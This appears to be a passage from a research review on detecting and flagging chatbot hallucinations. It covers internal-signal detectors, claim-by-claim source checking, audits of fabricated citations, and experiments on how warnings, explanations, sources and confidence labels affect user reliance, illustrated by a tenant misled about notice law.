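Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small open models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each hidden state into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

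To test whether these features affect the answer, the researchers changed them while the model was running. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. On average, though, the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

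The features seem to work partly by controlling how the model looks up facts. Later parts of the model normally use the name to retrieve information about what it refers to. The "unknown" feature makes them use the name less, and the "known" feature makes them use it more.

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarizes a related mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, signals inside the model favor declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress those signals. This suggests how a model can confidently invent a fact. A name may be common enough in the training text to activate these features even though the model has learned little about the person. The features then suppress the signals for declining, so if a user asks for the person's birthday, the model writes a plausible date even though it hasn't learned the real one.

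A model can also recognize a name and still get the facts about it wrong. The same post reports that in Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. A warning based only on whether the model recognizes the name would miss this error.

The model's own statements reflect these signals poorly. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. In a related model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that was stronger before wrong answers than right ones (AUROC 0.732). The same feature also responds to phrases such as "reasons unknown" in news reports.

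These experiments cover names in the user's question. Checking the tenant's question for unfamiliar names would have found none, because the chatbot was the one that introduced the Residential Notice Act.

Vaddi and Vaddi also switched off the neurons that best predicted wrong answers in three models. These neurons were useful for detecting errors, but switching them off changed the error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

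### Scores inflated by weak grading and answer length

To calculate a detector's AUROC, researchers first have to decide which answers were wrong. Many have used ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and counted any answer below a certain score as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that this can be badly misleading. If the reference answer is "Portugal", a correct reply of several sentences may be counted as a hallucination because few of its words match the reference. A detector that reacts to long answers will then appear good at finding hallucinations.

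The researchers regraded the same answers with GPT-4o-mini, which compares meaning instead of words. They checked both methods against human judgements of 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. GPT-4o-mini's agreement score was 0.72, and ROUGE's was 0.14. The table shows how changing the grader affected three detectors for Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches. Eigenscore measures how consistent repeated answers are inside the model.

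| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Some detectors scored higher under the new grading. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the score for perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and that for semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. The old grading therefore understated some scores and overstated others, though the largest errors were overstatements.

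Wrong answers also tended to be longer than correct ones, even with the better grading, so the researchers tried a detector that only measures the average length of ten answers. With five solved examples in the prompt, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, ahead of every other detector except semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama it reached 0.721, behind most of the others. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at more than 0.8 in both models, so it may have been measuring mostly length.

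Length is a poor basis for a warning. A long answer can be entirely correct, and a model could avoid the warning by being brief. In one experiment, repeating sentences in the answers without changing their content raised the AUROC under ROUGE grading from 0.85 to 0.96. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, which rewards a detector for flagging "I don't know". This problem is related to Kim and colleagues' finding that detectors flag expressed uncertainty more than confident errors.

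A good test therefore compares answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector based on internal signals. It divided the answers into four groups by length, and the AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. Among the longest tenth of answers, the AUROC was 0.865, but there were only 31 examples. So differences in length can't explain the detector's high score, though the test doesn't show whether the detector would work on other subjects.

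### Which results a user could see

The families differ in the errors they catch and in who can run them.

| Family | What it catches | What it misses | Could an ordinary user get the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Doubt about the next word | Confident errors; it also confuses doubt about wording with doubt about facts | Only if the provider reveals the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Doubt that the model puts into words | Errors stated with confidence | Yes, by asking, but the reply may be far from accurate |
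| Repeated samples | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | Errors that the model repeats every time | Yes, by asking again, or from a provider that pays for the extra answers |
| Activation probes | Patterns like those in the training examples, such as invented names and dates | Many false links between real things; often errors in new subjects | Only if the provider or another service runs a probe |

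The tenant could try repeated sampling without special software. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because the model may repeat an answer that is already in the conversation. If the answers disagree, the tenant would have good reason to look up the law, but answers that agree could still be wrong.

A highlighted citation is easier to act on than a score for the whole answer, because it shows the user what to check. But most providers of closed chatbots would have to build such highlighting themselves and choose the score above which words are flagged. A low cut-off catches more invented details but also marks many real names and dates as suspect. Users can't tell from the highlighting alone which cut-off the provider chose, or whether anyone tested the probe on their topic, such as tenancy law.

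## Tools that check an answer against sources

Tools that compare answers with outside sources can catch errors that a chatbot makes consistently. If a chatbot gives a tenant the same wrong notice period ten times out of ten, the answers show no sign of uncertainty, but they still conflict with the text of the law. The tools can also give the tenant a reason to believe a correct answer, such as a link to the statute.

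### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Many checking tools therefore follow a procedure that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) calls "decompose-then-verify":

1. Split the answer into short claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. Search a source, such as Wikipedia, the web or a set of medical guidelines, for passages about each claim.
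3. Judge whether the passages support the claim.

A language model usually splits the answer into claims and judges each one. The simplest tools label a claim "supported" or "not supported", while others make finer distinctions. For example, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also has labels for irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims.

Suppose the law that really applies to the tenant is the Tenancies Act (also invented), and the chatbot answers: "Tenants who pay monthly must give two months' notice, and they must give it in writing. Landlords must return the deposit within 14 days and pay interest on it." These two sentences contain four claims.

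| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who pay monthly must give two months' notice | Section 8 sets this period for monthly tenancies | Supported |
| Tenants must give notice in writing | Section 9 requires written notice | Supported |
| Landlords must return the deposit within 14 days | Section 21 gives landlords 30 days | Contradicted |
| Landlords must pay interest on the deposit | Nothing about interest | Not addressed |

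The claim about 14 days is false. The claim about interest is true, but the rule is in a separate regulation that the search didn't cover. A tool with only two verdicts would mark both claims "not supported", and the tenant might give up interest they are owed.

### Where errors enter

Splitting an answer into claims can remove words that a claim needs. "They must pay interest on it" is impossible to look up, and "Tenants must give two months' notice" is wrong if the rule covers only tenants who pay monthly. Such mistakes seem uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made sense only with the surrounding text.

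The search can miss the right passage or return a wrong one, such as a rule for shops and offices. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, checked answers about cancer treatment against medical guidelines. Their tool did better when it ran a new search for each claim than when it reused the passages the model had based its answer on.

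Searching for every claim is slow, so some tools take shortcuts. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one, FaStFact, that skips the search for some claims based on the model's confidence. This could let through errors that the model makes confidently. *Conformal Factuality Control* scores each claim by how similar a retrieved passage is to the question and to the claim. But "within 14 days" and "within 30 days" are very similar, so a claim that gives the wrong deadline for a deposit could score almost as high as one that gives the right deadline.

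Tools differ most in their final judgement. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five automatic checkers judge the same citations from AI research assistants' answers. The checkers marked from about 3% to about 18% of the citations as unsupported. The researchers then tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled. The table shows three of the checkers.

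| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The most lenient checker missed almost half of the unsupported claims, and the strictest rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. All three had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90, so they differ mainly in their threshold for accepting a claim.

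Goo and colleagues therefore set the line using examples that people have labelled. They take n citations known to be unsupported and sort them by the checker's support score, lowest first. The tool then flags any new citation that scores no higher than number k on this list, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of unsupported citations that the operator is willing to miss. With 99 examples and an α of 10%, k is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 examples, so the tool has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This guarantee fails if the new citations are harder to judge than the examples, and it puts no limit on how many good citations the tool flags.

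Vladika and colleagues had medically trained people evaluate their whole procedure, with GPT-4o both writing and checking the answers. The tool flagged 78% of the false claims in the questions they had used to tune it, but only 46% to 52% in three other sets. In those three sets, at least 85% of the claims it flagged were false. A flag was therefore good evidence of an error, but the lack of one was much weaker evidence that a claim was true. The tool also rewrote the claims it flagged, which improved half of the answers to 40 questions based on real patients and made 7.5% worse.

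### Before, during and after writing

When a chat service searches the web before the model writes, its interface may list the pages it found. The user can then see which pages the model received, but not which ones it used or whether it represented them accurately.

A model can also add citations as it writes. A link beside each claim saves the tenant a search, but the link is generated text and may be wrong unless the software restricts the model to pages it has retrieved. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, researchers asked nine chatbots about surgery. Four gave no references until asked, and then all nine did. However, Naboulsi found that asking for citations made some models invent far more of them.

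A tool that checks an answer after it is finished can show the user evidence against a claim as well as for it. However, the tool may find a source that played no part in producing the answer, so the link it provides can help the user judge the claim but doesn't show why the model made it.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* tests a stricter method for answering questions about hospital records. Software first chooses sentences from the record, and the model then writes its answer using only those sentences. This gives the reader a short list of sentences to compare with the answer.

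### Citations to sources that don't exist

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest three checks for a citation in a health answer: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. The tenant's original citation fails the first check because there is no Residential Notice Act. A link to the Tenancies Act after "within 14 days" would fail the second, and a link to a landlord's blog that gives the same figure would fail only the third.

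Early chatbots often cited sources that did not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study of 636 references in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Recent audits mostly find lower rates, but the results depend on the model, the subject and the number of references requested.

- In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open models access to biomedical databases and asked them research questions that nobody has answered yet. Of their 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) were invented. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary database failures as missing papers.
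- *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references on orthopaedic surgery. About 7% were invented, and only 49% were correct in every detail.
- *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% and 29% on two less-studied disorders. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory that models guess more about facts that are rare in their training text.
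- In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented references in lists of up to ten cardiology papers. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17%, all of them after the eleventh reference.

Web links can also be unreliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten systems, most of them now old, gave in answer to 100 research questions. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page, though some of these pages may have existed without being archived. By this measure, 3% to 13% of each system's links were invented. A "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 113 links per question, had the highest rate.

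Software can fix most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link checker, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it or required payment. A much smaller model used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

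Legal citations are harder to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0%. This implies that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Many legal databases also charge for access, and a checker with an incomplete database may report a real case as invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how complete the database is.

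### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link is weak evidence for the claim beside it. In the GPT-4o study, 21 of the 33 digital identifiers attached to invented references led to real articles on unrelated subjects. One of Jeong's models gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an article about eye medicine that never mentioned a vaccine.

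Jeong had a language model read the title and abstract of each real paper and judge whether the paper supported the claim. The model found no support in 15.9% of cases, and a second model found none in 10.6%. These failures were many times more common than invented papers. No medical experts have checked the verdicts, and in a small check, non-experts found fewer failures than the models did. Goo and colleagues report a range of 3% to 18% for the same kind of failure, so a published rate means little unless readers know which model or person did the checking.

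The best-known hallucination rate for legal tools combines several kinds of failure. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered test in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they retrieved documents before answering. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* describes these hallucinations as fabricated citations, but according to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), the test also covered incorrect answers and answers whose sources didn't support them. A lawyer who only checked that each case existed would miss many of these errors.

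### Sources that support the claim but are unreliable

None of these audits measures how often a chatbot relies on a bad source. The closest figure comes from Rao and colleagues, who found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links on expert questions led to the discussion site Reddit, compared with less than 1% for two other models. The Reddit share isn't an error rate, because a Reddit post can be correct and can be a good source for what people think, though it would be a poor source for a drug dose.

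Measuring reliability seems feasible. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, three experts graded the reliability of 313 references from two chatbots, and all three agreed on 300. But the right standard depends on the subject. A court ruling may support a claim word for word and still be useless because it is out of date or comes from another jurisdiction. For health claims, Peng and Feng would consider a study's design, its age and the people it covered.

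Peer-reviewed journals are not a complete safeguard, because the papers they publish can contain fake references. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 published biomedical papers. These are a tiny fraction of the 97.1 million references examined, but the rate has risen more than twelvefold since 2023. A chatbot that cites one of these papers would pass a check for whether the source exists.

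### Tracing an answer to the training data

Other tools look for an answer's wording in the text that the model learned from. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
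2. Keep the rarest stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The tool estimates rarity by multiplying together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and answer, and color the highlights to show the ranking.

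OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for text that matches its output. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because it uses an index that sorts every position in the data by the words that follow it. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and showed matching documents, so a user could open the original web page and judge whether to believe it.

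A match shows where the wording may have come from, but not that the claim is true. Training data includes fiction, mistakes and repealed laws, and a popular false sentence will match many documents. The highlighted text may not appear in any of the matched documents. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging matches can join fragments from different places. If one document contains "give notice in writing" and another contains "in writing within 14 days", the tool could highlight "give notice in writing within 14 days", which appears in neither document.

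A match also does not show that the document caused the model to write the sentence. If hundreds of other pages contain the same sentence, retraining the model without that document would probably make no difference. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes or as supporting evidence.

Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example, come closer to measuring causes. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared one such method with keyword search, which was better at finding passages that stated a fact but worse at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. The two methods' results became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

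*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions by training pairs of small models, one with and one without the texts that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. Comparing the two models showed whether the fact or pattern had been learned from those texts. The examples the influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

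The lack of a match doesn't show that a model's output is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often prevented OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first. Matches can also miss the most important part of an answer. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgements, 86% of the matching text was in the reasoning and about 1% in the decision. For the tenant, "two months" would match so many documents that the matches wouldn't help explain the answer.

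### Bias, omissions and questions without a source

Checking claims against sources can't reveal a biased judgement. The debt and income figures in the biased loan rejections would pass the check, because the bias is in how the model weighed them, which no source document records.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. If the chatbot doesn't mention that the tenant has to pay a fee for leaving within the first year, the verdicts on the four claims stay the same. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* treats omissions from hospital summaries as a separate kind of error from false additions. Software can look for omissions when it has a complete document to compare with the summary, as in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). For an open question, someone first has to decide what a complete answer should include.

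Other claims have no source at all. Vladika and colleagues let their checker use the patient details in the question as evidence, because no medical guideline would mention those details and the checker would otherwise have marked them false. Jeong's unsolved questions have no settled answer, so answers earn credit on a checklist for admitting what isn't known. One question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearing system can slow Alzheimer's disease, and a good answer has to acknowledge that no such treatment has entered a trial for the disease. If the tenant asks whether this landlord will accept a shorter notice period, no statute or web page can settle it, so "not addressed" is the right verdict on any confident reply.

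## Experiments on users: what warnings, confidence labels and sources do

A detector that correctly flags a false sentence does no good if the reader ignores the flag. Researchers test how readers respond by showing them chatbot answers with and without a warning, a confidence label or a list of sources.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such experiments and distinguishes between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it and acting on it. Nearly all the experiments measured whether people acted on the answers, but few measured suspicion directly. So when people followed fewer wrong answers, it was often unclear whether they had become more suspicious, checked more or simply rejected more answers.

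### How well people judge an unmarked answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers pick up on a model's uncertainty. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities. They then showed people the answer with the model's ordinary explanation, but without the confidence figure, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In their first experiment, 122 people judged 40 answers each. The table gives the AUROC for the model's confidence and for the participants' confidence in its answers.

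| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, most of their errors came from trusting wrong answers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging answers on it. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. A current chatbot would make far fewer errors.

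People don't do much better when they can question the chatbot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Their final answer agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where that answer was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The participants then tried each question again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

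### Explanations persuade, whether or not the answer is right

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version.

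Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested both explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which the participants didn't know. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the study's figures, show how often people's final answers would be correct if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way in both cases.

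| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers correct, Theta 50% right | Final answers correct, Theta 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

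The last column complicates the choice between them, because if a chatbot is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will improve their results, even if it makes them worse at noticing errors. On these figures, explanations alone lead to more correct answers than sources alone once the chatbot is right more than about 75% of the time. People given explanations would still follow more of its wrong answers than people given sources, which matters most when an error could do serious harm.

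An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong, though people often accept the answer anyway. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

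### Hedging in words

Early experiments found that people respond to hedging. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

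Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect how many people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people in a trivia task decided whether to rely on an answer or look it up themselves. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Many English speakers would treat the last two phrases as equivalent. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the exact figures are uncertain.

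How people interpret a hedge also depends on the subject. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though both were equally common. A chatbot that uses the same words for the same level of confidence may therefore give users different impressions depending on the subject.

Yona and colleagues want models to choose words that match their internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this by selecting only the judgements from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

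However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They had good reason to doubt some of the model's answers but didn't know the right ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The tenant can therefore learn from a hedge that "one month" is doubtful, but still has to look up the law or ask someone who knows it.

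### Sources that few people open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that Theta's sources, which were real and relevant, mostly gave accurate information. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened any of them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The difference is probably not due to opening sources alone, because people who open them may be more careful in general. Those who opened sources also spent about twice as long on each question.

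Sources also impressed people who didn't read them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised the average rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, although people opened a link in only 28% of these cases. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

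In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether even irrelevant citations have this effect. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The "valid" citations were the top results of a web search that the software ran after ChatGPT had written the answer. The "random" citations came from other participants' questions.

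Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations were associated with an increase of about 0.4 points and random ones with about 0.1. The increase of 0.1 is weak evidence for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raise trust. Their analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences between groups look more certain than they are.

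Participants could see where a citation led only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. Those who checked tended to give lower trust ratings, perhaps because doubtful people check more. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations. Surprisingly, people who found an irrelevant citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

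### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question on their own, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers chose good and bad advice at random, and each participant saw it in one of four forms:

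- Plain advice, with an answer and an explanation.
- The same advice with a disclaimer reminding the reader to verify it.
- The same advice with uncertain words highlighted in pink or red, based on their token probabilities.
- An implicit answer, in which the advice argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The next table shows how often people followed the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

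| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced overreliance. People who saw highlighting or an implicit answer also followed less of the good advice, but those decreases were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed, and none of the three did so on the jars. None of them significantly affected the share of correct final answers to the LSAT questions.

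The disclaimer's success is encouraging because a disclaimer is easy to add, but the result comes from two questions and was barely statistically significant. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one experiment they describe, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on whether the students took its diagnostic advice.

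The other two changes also had drawbacks. When participants had to finish the jar calculation themselves, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt. Those who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Across all the LSAT conditions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they made the right choice, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well.

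### Why less reliance is not always better reliance

A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. Without a warning, users follow 90% of its answers, right or wrong. A general warning makes them more cautious about every answer, so they follow only 70%. With a targeted warning, which appears mostly on wrong answers, they follow 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

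| | No warning | General warning | Targeted warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 72 | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Right answers followed plus wrong answers rejected | 74 | 62 | 80 |

The general warning prevents 4 mistakes but makes users reject 16 additional correct answers. A study that measured only overreliance would miss those rejections and make the warning look successful.

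This drawback would not show up in an experiment where half of the answers were wrong, because users would make 50 appropriate decisions out of 100 with or without the general warning. Bo and colleagues' real figures for the LSAT questions show a similar effect. If half of the advice is good, highlighting raises the number of appropriate decisions from 55 to 57 out of 100. If 80% is good and people behave the same way, highlighting lowers it from 62 to 54.

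Rejecting a correct answer does little harm if the user then looks it up. A tenant who doubts a correct "two months" and reads the statute loses only a few minutes. In most of these experiments, though, participants weren't allowed to search, so those who rejected an answer had to guess. The results therefore probably overstate how much caution harms people who have the time and skill to check.

Blanchard and colleagues consider specific warnings more promising than general ones. They cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. A similar warning for the tenant might be that the chatbot often invents the names of laws.

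### What people think "85% confident" means

A confidence label can be specific to one answer, but it helps only if people understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied this in 2025 through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Several of them worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them sample conversations with labels such as "85%" and "high confidence". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but disagreed about what the label meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the extent to which the answer matched its source. One took high confidence to mean the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check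 it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

These readings would lead the tenant to act differently. Suppose the chatbot's answer, "one month", was labelled "85% confident". If the label was well calibrated, a tenant who read it as a probability would know that about one such answer in seven is wrong. A tenant who took it to mean that the chatbot had looked up the Act would have no reason to look it up again.

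Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high", because numbers seemed more exact. Ulmer and colleagues describe similar findings from research on human conversation, where listeners tend to prefer numbers but speakers tend to prefer words. The interviewees also wanted to know where the percentage came from. They wanted each source beside the claim it supported, with the relevant passage quoted, because opening and reading a whole page takes effort. One admitted they probably wouldn't check a source when in a rush.

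### What people say they check

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. About 95% said they verified its answers at least some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The most common methods were searching online, reading the sources the chatbot provided and seeing what other people had written. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

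Of those surveyed, 59% checked information to be sure it was accurate for their own use, 52% to be sure before sharing it, and 39% when the subject was important. Knowing when a chatbot was unsure mattered most to them for health (79%), legal questions (77%) and financial decisions (72%).

Such surveys probably overstate how much people check, because people are reluctant to admit that they don't. Most of Theta's users never opened a source, and Ding and colleagues' participants rarely even looked at a web address. But those tasks had no real consequences, and people may well check more when their health or money is at risk.

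About 95% of the people surveyed were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether a chatbot's answer was accurate, but the experiment suggests that many of them were mistaken.

### An experiment on 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of one conversation with a chatbot. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. In the wrong answers, the chatbot advised watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

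The screenshot had either no factuality indicator or one of five kinds: a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about confidence. All but the source icons alone showed either high confidence (85%, for example) or low confidence (30%). The researchers assigned these levels regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

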